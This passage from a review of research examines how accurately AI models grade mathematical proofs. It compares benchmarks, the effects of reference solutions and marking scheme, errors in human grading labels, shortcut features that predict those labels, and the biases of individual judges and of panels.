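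In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) independently observed the first failure in Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the judge repeated the wrong result without recalculating it. The judge also erred by being too strict, treating a matter of style as an error in reasoning.

One experiment tested whether a model judge was already leaning towards a verdict before it wrote its explanation. Researchers recorded the model's internal activations just before it discussed a flawed step, and compared the runs in which it caught the flaw with those in which it missed it. Adding the average difference to the activations in new runs made the judge stricter, and it then found the error in a problem about bandages. When the same change was applied to every solution, the judge caught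 more flaws but also rejected more sound work. The experiment supports the view that a judge's written explanation can be a justification for a verdict it was already likely to give, so a long and confident explanation does not prove that the judge checked anything.

More reasoning still helps on average, although it seemed to hurt GPT-4 in the 2024 question-answering tests. On Hard2Verify, raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort increased its balanced F1 from 61.5 to 74.6.

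### Whether checking is easier than solving

Some problems are clearly easier to check than to solve. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be very hard, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them together. A proof written in ordinary language has no equivalent shortcut, so it is an open question, for each kind of problem and judge, whether checking the proof is easier than writing it.

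Pandit and colleagues offer some evidence that checking a solution is easier than writing one. They had each of the three models that wrote the Hard2Verify solutions judge its own work. On nearly all problems, the share of steps a model judged accurately was higher than the share it had written correctly. But if 60% of the steps in a solution are correct, a judge that passes every step without reading it is also right 60% of the time. The result therefore shows that the judges did better than blanket approval, which is a weaker claim than that checking is easy.

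Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *From Calculation to Adjudication* that solutions to harder problems are also harder to judge. Their judges read two solutions to the same problem and, without a reference answer, decided whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. The table shows how often three of the judges were right on grade-school problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice algebra problems (AQUA-RAT) and competition problems (MATH).

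| Judge | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 74.5% | 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 89.2% | 72.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.3% | 61.0% | 50.4% |

The best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and they did worst when both were wrong. Proof grading shows the same asymmetry, although this test counts only final answers. The accuracy of the judge and the two solvers on the problems themselves explained 85% to 93% of the variation in judging accuracy, depending on the judge. A model that does poorly on a type of problem is therefore likely to do poorly at judging solutions to it.

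The judges also favoured stronger solvers when those solvers were wrong. When the weaker of two models had the right answer and the stronger one did not, judges often picked the right solution less than 20% of the time. Stephan and colleagues could predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts from simple features of the writing, which suggests that style influenced the judges. They concluded that a third model was more useful as another solver than as a judge, because the majority answer among the three solvers was a better choice than the answer the third model would have picked as a judge. These were 2024 models, and majority voting only works for problems with a final answer, since two different proofs can both be right.

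People have a similar difficulty. The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training and only had to find errors, but they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them reference solutions.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen models judge one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 academic knowledge questions and 901 problems of reasoning in ordinary language, including logic puzzles and arguments in short passages. On easy problems, a judge's own ability to solve problems made little difference to its judging. On problems of medium difficulty, better solvers were steadily better judges. On hard problems, judging improved only once a model's solving ability passed a threshold.

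Harder problems mainly made the judges reject more correct answers, and had no consistent effect on how many wrong ones they caught. This seems to conflict with the finding that weak judges readily pass sound proofs, probably because these problems had definite answers. A judge can work out its own answer, get it wrong, and reject a correct solution that disagrees with it. With a proof, the judge has no final answer to compare, so it tends to pass the proof if it finds nothing wrong.

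The solver's ability had the opposite effect. Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to catch, while correct ones were only slightly easier to recognise. Hard2Verify also found that all three judges detected mistakes most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers. A judge that works well on today's solutions may therefore miss a larger share of a stronger model's errors, even if that model makes fewer.

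Both of Zhou and colleagues' main patterns, for difficult problems and for strong solvers, also appeared outside mathematics. Even a judge that ranks near the top on olympiad proofs can have trouble finding errors in other kinds of reasoning. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues report results on DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long pieces of model reasoning about science, programming and general problems, with human labels for the flawed parts. GPT-5.4 scored a balanced F1 of 61.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, well below their 83.9 and 73.7 on olympiad proofs. The two tests also differ in length and labelling, so the drop does not show that mathematics is easier to judge.

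## What a reference solution or marking scheme gives the judge

In blind grading, the judge receives only the problem and the candidate solution, so it has to work out what a correct solution needs while checking the candidate. Adding a reference solution (a full correct solution) or a marking scheme (a list of what earns or loses points on that problem) to the prompt can reduce how much the judge has to work out itself. Competition organisers write both for their human graders, so developers can often get them for olympiad problems.

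In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried giving GPT-4 a reference answer, after they saw it misgrade elementary problems that it could solve. They had it compare answers to ten mathematics questions from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, which made 20 judgements. With the ordinary prompt, it called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when the prompt contained a reference answer.

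GPT-4 wrote the reference in this test itself, in a separate run without the candidate answers in the prompt, so the reference added no knowledge that GPT-4 lacked. It probably helped by keeping the candidates' mistakes out of GPT-4's own working. When GPT-4 solved the problem with the candidate answers in the prompt, it often made the same mistake they had. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the effect, and the difference between 6 failures and 3 could easily be chance.

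### What the judge can compare

Suppose the reference solution to the earlier problem of minimising 1/x + 4/y, with x and y positive and x + y = 1, is the proof by substitution. A judge with this reference can see that most of the proof is an argument for the lower bound. It can then check the solution that only tries three values of x for a similar argument and see that it is missing.

Another candidate multiplies the expression by x + y, which is 1 and so changes nothing:

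(x + y)(1/x + 4/y) = 5 + y/x + 4x/y ≥ 5 + 2√4 = 9

The last two terms have a product of 4, so their sum is at least 4, with equality when y = 2x, which gives x = 1/3. This proof is complete, but it shares almost nothing with the reference except the number 9 and the point where the expression reaches it, so comparison confirms only those two facts. The judge still has to check the inequality without help from the reference, as it would in blind grading, and a judge that relies too heavily on the reference may reject the proof for being different.

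A marking scheme divides the comparison into parts and assigns points to each. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes the scheme for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme gives one point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two points for each of three later steps. It accepts either of two standard arguments for the final step. It also sets limits, such as a maximum of three points for a solution that stops after the second step and no credit for working through specific examples. Such a scheme can allow for other approaches only if its writer thought of them or the judge can recognise an equivalent step.

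### ProofBench and ProofGrader

To measure what each kind of material contributes, Ma and colleagues built a dataset called ProofBench. It has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, 435 in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Five people with experience of high-level competitions then graded the proofs from 0 to 7. They were told to treat the scheme as a guide and to give full credit for valid proofs that took a different approach.

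The main measure is mean absolute error, the average distance in points between the judge's grade and the experts' grade. If the experts give a proof 3 and the judge gives it 5, the error is 2. The table shows the error of six judges with four sets of materials.

| Judge | Blind | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.680 | 1.330 | 1.069 | 0.964 |
| GPT-5 | 1.708 | 1.400 | 1.018 | 1.055 |
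| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.107 | 1.910 | 1.142 | 1.342 |
| o4-mini | 1.914 | 1.504 | 1.234 | 1.367 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.842 | 2.736 | 1.298 | 1.357 |
| GPT-4o | 3.001 | 2.371 | 1.827 | 2.197 |

Every judge did better with a reference than without one, and better still with a marking scheme. Only o3 did best with both. The other five had lower errors with the scheme alone, although for GPT-5 the difference was very small. This may be because adding the reference to the scheme made all six judges more generous, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. With the scheme alone, o3 had been too harsh, so adding the reference brought its average grade very close to the experts'. Four of the others were already too generous, and the reference made them more so.

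Ma and colleagues also varied the instructions for using the materials. o3 did best when the instructions let it credit a valid alternative at the equivalent step of the scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme strictly, which suggests that weaker judges gave too much credit when they had to decide what counted as equivalent. Splitting the task into two stages, first looking for errors and then assigning a grade, helped o4-mini but made o3 worse.

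The final system, ProofGrader, gives o3 both materials and the flexible instructions, and takes the median of five separate gradings. This is repeated voting by one model, not a panel. ProofGrader's error is 0.926, which is 0.754 lower than o3's in a single blind grading. The marking scheme accounts for 0.611 of the improvement, adding the reference then accounts for 0.105, and voting accounts for 0.038. The split depends partly on the order. If o3 gets the reference first, the reference accounts for 0.350 and the scheme for 0.366. Voting contributes little in either case, and only 0.055 even when compared with the average error of the five single gradings, 0.981. The median also slightly beat the best of the five, which had an error of 0.944, so voting removes the risk of relying on an unlucky run.

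Blind grading went wrong mainly on bad proofs. When a proof deserved 0 to 2 points, o3 without materials gave it 1.7 points too many on average. On proofs worth 5 to 7 points, o3 graded 0.8 points higher with the materials than without them. Ma and colleagues suggest that a blind judge has trouble telling how much progress a proof has made towards a full solution. A marking scheme provides this information by stating what each part is worth.

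Some of the scheme's benefit comes from giving the judge the same scheme that the human graders used, which shows it how they were told to divide the points. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving o3 new schemes. Its error was 0.964 with the graders' scheme, 1.156 with a second scheme from the same model and prompt, 1.196 with a scheme that o3 had written, and 1.330 with the reference solution alone. Using a different scheme from the graders therefore removed more than half of the scheme's benefit over the reference alone. A developer who writes a new scheme for a new problem can expect this smaller gain.

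ProofGrader still sometimes gave too much credit to solutions that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even when their central claims were false. At other times it took off too many points for an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, or penalised one flaw twice.

### Choosing the best of sixteen proofs

A judge can also choose among several attempts at the same problem. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and three experts graded all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader picked had an average human grade of 4.14 out of 7, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a plain o3 judge that could only pass or fail each proof. Always picking the proof with the highest human grade would have given an average of 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the pass/fail judge and the best possible choice.

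Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof with a grade of 6 or 7, so the 78% does not mean that the judge found correct proofs 78% of the time. On the other 15 problems, a judge can raise the average only by choosing a failed proof with a higher grade. A judge with a seven-point scale can do this, but a pass/fail judge that rejects all 16 proofs cannot rank them.

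Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the selection test with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B, and averaged 32 judgements for each proof. With seven-point grading, the models still chose proofs with higher grades, but they were not consistently better at finding correct ones than with pass/fail grading. Giving the judges a reference solution or a marking scheme did not improve selection, and Qwen3-235B did worse with them. With so few problems, one different choice changes the success rate by more than three percentage points, so small differences between methods mean little.

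### Planted errors

A reference is less useful when a flawed solution closely resembles it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) built such solutions from correct solutions to the six 2025 USAMO problems. They picked a target grade for each new version and inserted errors that would lower its score to that grade under the marking scheme, most often logical gaps and misapplied theorems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7.

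Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for grades on a scale. Ordinary kappa treats a 6 and a 0 as equally wrong when the other grader gave a 7. The weighted version penalises each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of solutions to which one grader gave grade i and the other gave grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. A three-point disagreement carries nine times the penalty of a one-point disagreement.

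The two experts reached a kappa of 0.76. No model reached 0.70, a common minimum for automated scoring in education, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. The best model reached 0.53 in blind grading. The table gives the kappas of nine judges, with each judge's grade taken as the most frequent of 16 votes.

| Judge | With reference and scheme | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning mode) | 0.65 | 0.49 |
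| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reasoning mode) | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.06 | 0.25 |

Ospanov and colleagues name two small models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, that agreed with the experts better without the materials. The evidence for GPT-5-mini is weak, because its average kappa over single gradings was 0.42 with the materials and 0.46 without, a difference smaller than the usual variation between its runs. The effect is clearer for Qwen3.5-27B, which scored 0.29 with the materials and 0.45 without. Kimi-K2.5 also agreed better without them.

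All four models gave much higher grades when they had the materials. Qwen3-8B's final grades were on average 3.0 points too high with them and 1.3 without. Ospanov and colleagues think small models use the scheme as a "surface-form anchor", going through its lines and awarding most of the points on each. They also saw small models fail to follow the reference solution and make up parts of their assessment. Over-grading is more likely when a solution has a planted error, because it began as a correct solution and much of it still matches the scheme.

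The reference solution and marking scheme helped much more on ProofBench than on the planted errors. GPT-5's blind error was about the same on both datasets, at 1.71 points on ProofBench and 1.66 on the planted errors. With both materials, it fell to 1.06 on ProofBench but only to 1.51 on the planted errors. GPT-4o improved on ProofBench but became a full point worse on the planted errors. This is probably because many failed proofs written by models are missing large parts of the argument, which a comparison can reveal, while a planted error may be a single bad step in a solution that looks complete. Because the researchers created every planted-error solution by damaging a correct one, that dataset provides little evidence about how judges treat valid proofs that take a different route from the reference.

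Repeated votes helped only a little here too. With full materials, the majority grade from 16 votes had a kappa 5.46% higher on average than a single grading, which would raise a kappa of 0.50 to about 0.53. The researchers had set the models to vary little between runs, which limits how much voting can help.

Ospanov and colleagues got more from their own method, MABGrader. The model writes a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly rates how fair these grades are, rating those that look promising or uncertain more often. This raised kappa from 0.30 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only from 0.64 to 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method depends on a reference solution and marking scheme, so it does not work for blind grading.

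### Why a rubric sometimes barely helps

Mahdavi and colleagues found that giving Qwen3-30B, an open-weight reasoning model, a marking scheme made almost no difference when it graded competition proofs. The model graded proofs from three 2025 competitions as correct or incorrect, by majority vote over five gradings. Its precision was 22.9% without the marking scheme and 24.5% with it. But on a separate set of solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers, the marking scheme raised precision from 60.4% to 92.3%.

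What the rubric contained helps explain the two results. For the problems with final answers, it contained only the correct answer. The judge could compare two numbers and ignore the derivation, and Mahdavi and colleagues used only the final answer to decide whether a verdict was right. This tests how well the judge checks answers, but doesn't show whether it had become better at following an argument.

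They also tested judges on the ProofBench proofs, counting proofs graded 6 or 7 as correct, and there the rubric did help. The last column below, derived from the precision and recall in each test, shows how the number of false acceptances changed when the judge received the rubric.

| Judge and test | Precision without rubric | Precision with rubric | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, 2025 contest proofs | 22.9% | 24.5% | down 8% |
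| Qwen3-30B, ProofBench | 39.2% | 60.8% | down 61% |
| Qwen3-30B, final answers | 60.4% | 92.3% | down 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 2025 contest proofs | 46.3% | 44.3% | up 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ProofBench | 73.6% | 80.0% | down 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, final answers | 86.2% | 99.6% | down 98% |

For both judges, the rubric helped most with final answers, less with ProofBench and hardly at all with the 2025 contest proofs. The difference between the two sets of proofs is harder to explain. The ProofBench judges used the same schemes as the human graders, and Ma and colleagues' experiment with new schemes shows that sharing a scheme with the human graders makes a judge look better. But many of the 2025 contest proofs also came with the schemes written for their human grading, so this can't be the whole explanation. The sets may also differ in the kinds of flaws they contain. A scheme makes a missing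 part easy to spot, but it doesn't stop a judge from awarding points for a false step that it accepts as correct.

The measures also differ. Ma and colleagues scored judges by how far they were from the correct grade on a scale of 0 to 7, so a judge's score improves if a marking scheme leads it to give a partial proof the 2 points it deserves instead of 4. On a pass/fail test, both grades count as a fail, so the judge's score doesn't change. A marking scheme can therefore greatly improve the grading of partial work while doing little to stop a judge from passing a flawed proof.

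Mahdavi and colleagues found such errors in a smaller test, in which GPT-5 graded 48 attempts by GPT-OSS at the two hard final problems of the 2025 USAMO. All 48 attempts had critical errors, but GPT-5 passed 7 of them. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote over five gradings fixed this. GPT-5 was the stronger model, so a judge can make these mistakes even when it is more capable than the solver.

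Training a judge with a rubric did not solve this either. Mahdavi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B on human verdicts, with and without rubrics in the prompt. On the 2025 contest proofs, the version trained with rubrics reached a precision of 39.7%. The version trained without them reached 54.0%, or 59.7% when given a rubric at test time. Perhaps a model trained with rubrics learns to depend on comparing proofs with the rubric and gets less practice at finding errors on its own.

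### Proofs that have no reference

A new theorem has no reference solution or marking scheme. The proof under review may be the only one, and Ospanov and colleagues describe writing a good marking scheme without a reference as a difficult open problem. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusions to olympiad-style proofs. The relevant figures for a judge of research mathematics are therefore the blind ones, which are a kappa of at most 0.53 on the planted errors and an error of 1.68 points for o3 on ProofBench.

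Even these results may overstate how well judges would grade research. Solutions to olympiad problems are public, so a judge may have learned them in training and be grading only partly blind. Ma and colleagues found that models wrote worse proofs for problems released after their training data ended, which is consistent with this, but the newer problems could also have been harder. On the other hand, the newest judges in these tests date from April 2026, and later models may grade better.

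The judge could try to write its own reference, as GPT-4 did in 2023. Ospanov and colleagues suggest a version of this, having the judge first draft an outline of the expected proof. The method worked for GPT-4 because the problems were elementary enough for it to solve alone. For a new theorem, the judge would first have to find a proof, and if that proof contained an error, the judge might reject a sound proof that disagreed with its own.

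## How human grades set and limit the measurement

Most measurements of how well an AI judge grades proofs compare its grades with those of human experts. If the experts overlook a flaw and the judge catches it, the comparison counts the judge's correct verdict as a mistake. The experts' mistakes matter little for a weak judge, which makes far more of its own, but they can determine where a strong judge ranks.

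### The Open Proof Corpus

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains expert verdicts on 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. The 13 graders had competed at the IMO or reached the last stages of selection for it. Each grader saw the problem, the official solution if there was one, and an anonymous proof, then marked the proof correct or incorrect and gave a reason. Written guidelines limited how many omissions and small slips a correct proof could contain. Graders could decline to grade a proof or flag their verdict as uncertain, and they flagged fewer than 3% of proofs.

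After grading several hundred proofs, the graders also began to receive lists of possible problems from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, but not its verdicts. They said the lists made them faster and more accurate, but the lists could also have biased their verdicts towards the model's. Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini's verdicts agreed with the graders' before and after the change and found no significant difference.

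Two people graded about 10% of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. Mahdavi and colleagues treat this figure as the accuracy of a human grader, but it is the agreement between two graders, and the accuracy of each one is probably higher. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each makes mistakes independently with probability p, then

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904

which gives p ≈ 0.05, so each grader is right about 95% of the time. Independence is a generous assumption. Most disagreements arose because a grader had overlooked an error, and if an error is hard to see, both graders may miss it. They then agree on a wrong verdict, and the true error rate is above 5%.

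### Why the corpus can't rank strong judges

Dekoninck and colleagues tested model judges on 292 of the proofs. The table shows how often some of these judges matched the human verdict, with a single grading and with a majority vote over five gradings.

| Judge | One grading | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Grok 4 | 88.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 83.8% | 88.1% |
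| o3 | 83.1% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

OPC-R1-8B is a small model that the team trained on other proofs from the corpus, which probably inflates its score here. Mahdavi and colleagues later got 87.7% from GPT-OSS-120B with eight votes.

Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that the best models judge proofs at a human level. This is fair in that GPT-5 agreed with a human grader about as often as a second human did. But similar agreement rates don't show that GPT-5 and the humans make equally many mistakes, or the same ones.

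GPT-5 with five votes matched about 265 of the 292 labels, and GPT-OSS-120B with eight votes matched 256, a difference of about nine proofs. At a label error rate of 5%, about 15 of the labels are wrong, and nobody knows which.

Suppose graders passed 15 flawed proofs by mistake and graded the other 277 correctly. A perfect judge would reject all 15 and agree with the graders on 277 of 292 proofs, or 95%. A weaker judge that overlooked the flaws in ten of those 15 but made no other mistakes would agree on 287, or 98%. The weaker judge would rank higher because it repeated ten of the graders' mistakes.

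The corpus can still distinguish GPT-5 from Claude Sonnet 4, since they are 46 proofs apart. Mahdavi and colleagues judged the corpus too noisy for evaluating or further training the strongest models, and used it to train only a weaker one, Qwen3-30B.

### Proofs that people passed and a judge rejected

Huang and colleagues examined disputed human grades in IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 graded olympiad solutions. They read a model judge's objections to proofs that it had rejected but human graders had given full marks. The judge had checked each proof several times, as a whole and in parts, and a single objection was enough to reject it.

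| Judge | Rejections reviewed | Nonsense | Minor error | Critical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In 27 of the 50 cases from the three stronger judges, the human graders had missed a critical error or a gap that was hard to repair, but the benchmark counts all 50 as false rejections. For Qwen3-30B, the human labels were nearly always right, and 18 of its 20 objections came from misunderstanding the problem or the proof. Label errors therefore lower the stronger judges' scores most.

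One of the disputed proofs is meant to find every function on the integers that satisfies a certain equation. In each of the last two cases, where the function is zero exactly at the multiples of 2 or of 3, the proof gives one function but doesn't show that there are no others. The graders gave this proof 7 out of 7, although it has the same kind of gap as the solution that tried three values of x.

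Huang and colleagues were checking objections raised by their own method, and they describe no independent second review. They looked only at proofs that people had passed, so their counts leave out any sound proofs that people had failed. They report shares of the disputed proofs, which don't give the error rate of the whole benchmark.

For a third dataset of university-level problems, Huang and colleagues used GPT-5's labels to test weaker judges. This avoids some human oversights, but a judge then gains points for repeating GPT-5's mistakes. These labels also can't show whether any judge is better than GPT-5.

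### Scoring well without reading the proof

A judge can also match human labels by picking up on features that happen to go with correct proofs. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a small classifier on text embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's content and style) from a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. On the 292 test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, the classifier matched 75.3% of the labels, more than Claude Sonnet 4 did in a single grading.

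They then wrote a rule that needs no model. It passes a proof only if the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains a divider made of three hyphens. This rule matched 65.1% of the labels because of two accidental patterns in the dataset. Models often get geometry wrong, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, tend to separate sections with that divider.

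The second result is weak evidence that shortcuts work. Only 36% of the test proofs are correct, so a judge that fails every proof scores 64%. The triangle rule beats that baseline by about three proofs, and GPT-4.1, at 61.4%, falls below it. The classifier beats the baseline by about 33 proofs, which is much stronger evidence.

Mahdavi and colleagues designed their set of 19 final-answer problems to block such shortcuts. Each problem has as many solutions with right answers as with wrong ones, so a judge can't gain by guessing from the topic. Training on the corpus had more than doubled Qwen3-30B's precision on contest proofs. On this balanced set, however, precision rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, which is within the normal variation between runs, and the share of solutions with right answers that the judge passed fell from 67% to 17%.

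Some of those new rejections may have been justified, since bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. But a solution with a wrong answer is certainly flawed, and more than a third of the solutions the trained judge passed had wrong answers. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to detect missing justifications and to be stricter in general, without getting much better at following the mathematics.

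### When correct proofs are rare

Even with perfect labels, a judge's score can depend on what share of the proofs are correct. But a judge that passes 90% of correct proofs and 10% of flawed ones has an accuracy of 90% whatever the mix.

| Sound proofs | Sound, passed | Flawed, passed | Precision | Accuracy of failing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 80% |
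| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% | 98% |

The judge is equally skilled in every row. In the last row, five out of six proofs it passes are flawed, and a judge that never passed anything would have higher accuracy. Such a judge would score no better than chance on balanced accuracy or Cohen's kappa, but neither metric measures how far a user can trust a pass.

Judges grading difficult problems fall in the lower rows of the table. GPT-5 graded 48 flawed olympiad attempts and passed seven, so its accuracy was 85% and its precision was zero. Precision also depends on the prompt. With a general-purpose prompt, Qwen3-30B passed nearly every sound proof from the 2025 contests, but its precision was 18%. With a stricter prompt, precision rose to 58% and recall fell to 87%.

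### Lenient and harsh judges

Olympiad proofs have unusually settled grading standards. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 272 university mathematics problems from ten fields, at late undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models attempted each problem, and seven model judges graded all the attempts. The 48 human graders had doctoral-level training and worked in the field they graded. Together they spent over 1,000 hours grading, with two graders per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements.

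Grades ran from 0 to 1, and 0.9 or more counted as a pass. That threshold allows a small oversight but not a logical error. Every problem had two marking schemes, which GPT-5.2 Pro drafted and the experts revised. The expert scheme lets a proof use standard graduate-level theorems. The course-specific scheme deducts points for advanced theorems that the proof does not derive. The human graders used only the expert scheme, while the AI judges graded once with each scheme.

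Human graders passed 67.7% of the proofs. With the expert scheme, DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and Llama 4 Maverick 90.2%. The table shows the judges' errors with the course-specific scheme, measured against the same human grades.

| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
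| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

Even the harshest judges passed about a third of the flawed proofs. An overall pass rate can hide such errors because false acceptances and false rejections offset each other. With the expert scheme, DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the human pass rate, but it passed 39.6% of flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 proofs, that is 128 false acceptances and 83 false rejections, or 211 wrong verdicts.

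The set-up may have made some judges look worse, because they had to give a grade before explaining it. A model that does not reason before it answers had no chance to check the proof. However, Gonzalez and colleagues also examined runs in which judges could write an analysis, and these judges often described a serious flaw and then still gave a generous grade.

The AI judges sometimes gave credit for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. When a solver failed to respond, the "proof" consisted of the problem statement and an error message. Human graders gave these 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave several of them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for "including the correct problem context and formatting". These grades inflate average scores but are too low to count as passes. Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick also gave somewhat higher grades to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting. The correlations were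 0.17 and 0.16, so typesetting accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in their grades.

### Whether the biases would cancel in a panel

Gonzalez and colleagues recommend using several judges because a solver's pass rate can change greatly with the choice of judge. They did not test a panel, but the error rates they report allow a rough estimate of how one would perform.

Suppose GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 decide by majority vote, and their errors are independent. Based on the rates in the table, the panel would pass a flawed proof about 34% of the time, which is no real improvement on GPT-5.2 Pro alone. False rejections would fall to about 2%. The difference arises because voting removes rare errors much better than common ones, and these judges' more common error is passing a flawed proof.

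Pairing a harsh judge with a lenient one does not help either. If DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick replace Gemini and Claude on the panel, the false acceptance rate rises to about 45%. Llama votes to pass most flawed proofs, so the panel accepts them if just one of the other two judges misses the flaw. Real judges also tend to miss the same flaws, so both panels would do worse than estimated.

The judges often leaned the same way on the same kind of proof. Averaging their grades could cancel some bias where they leaned in opposite directions, but it would keep any bias they shared. In combinatorics, Llama's average grade was 0.36 above the human average and Qwen's was 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 was 0.14 below and Grok 4 was 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues describe the judges as generally lenient in discrete mathematics and harsh in continuous analysis, though each field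 has only about 27 problems on average.

Using judges from different makers might still help with self-grading. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges barely favoured their own model family once the human grade was controlled for, with effects between −0.014 and +0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models were less accurate when grading their own proofs than when grading others'. For example, o3 graded 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with at least 84.8% of those by each of the other three models. A judge may therefore treat its own family fairly on average but still have trouble finding mistakes in its own proofs.

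### Disagreement about truth and about standards

On the earlier problem of minimising 1/x + 4/y with x + y = 1, a proof could cite the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard theorem about sums of products:

(x + y)(1/x + 4/y) ≥ (1 + 2)² = 9

A proof could instead cite the theorem and then only have to note that x = 1/3 gives 9. An olympiad grader would give this full marks, while a teacher who had set the problem as a calculus exercise might not. Both agree that the theorem is true and applies, but they disagree about the standard. If one grader thinks the proof with three trial values is complete and another does not, they disagree about whether the argument proves the claim, and one of them is wrong.

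Disagreements over human grades come from both overlooked errors and differing standards. In the Open Proof Corpus, most disputes were about overlooked errors, probably because detailed guidelines had settled many questions of standards. Huang and colleagues' "minor" objections are mostly about standards. In one of their examples, GPT-5 found a sign error that later cancelled out and left the conclusion intact. Huang and colleagues would have given the proof 5 or 6 points instead of 7. The difference is small, but a benchmark that counts only full marks as correct would count the proof as incorrect.

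In *QEDBENCH*, some of the judges' harshness in complex analysis also seems to come from different standards. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that human graders accepted routine steps in contour integrals without the derivations the judges required. The human graders did not always follow their own grading scheme. Their instructions allowed standard theorems, but they often took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a proof used an advanced theorem to skip its central argument.

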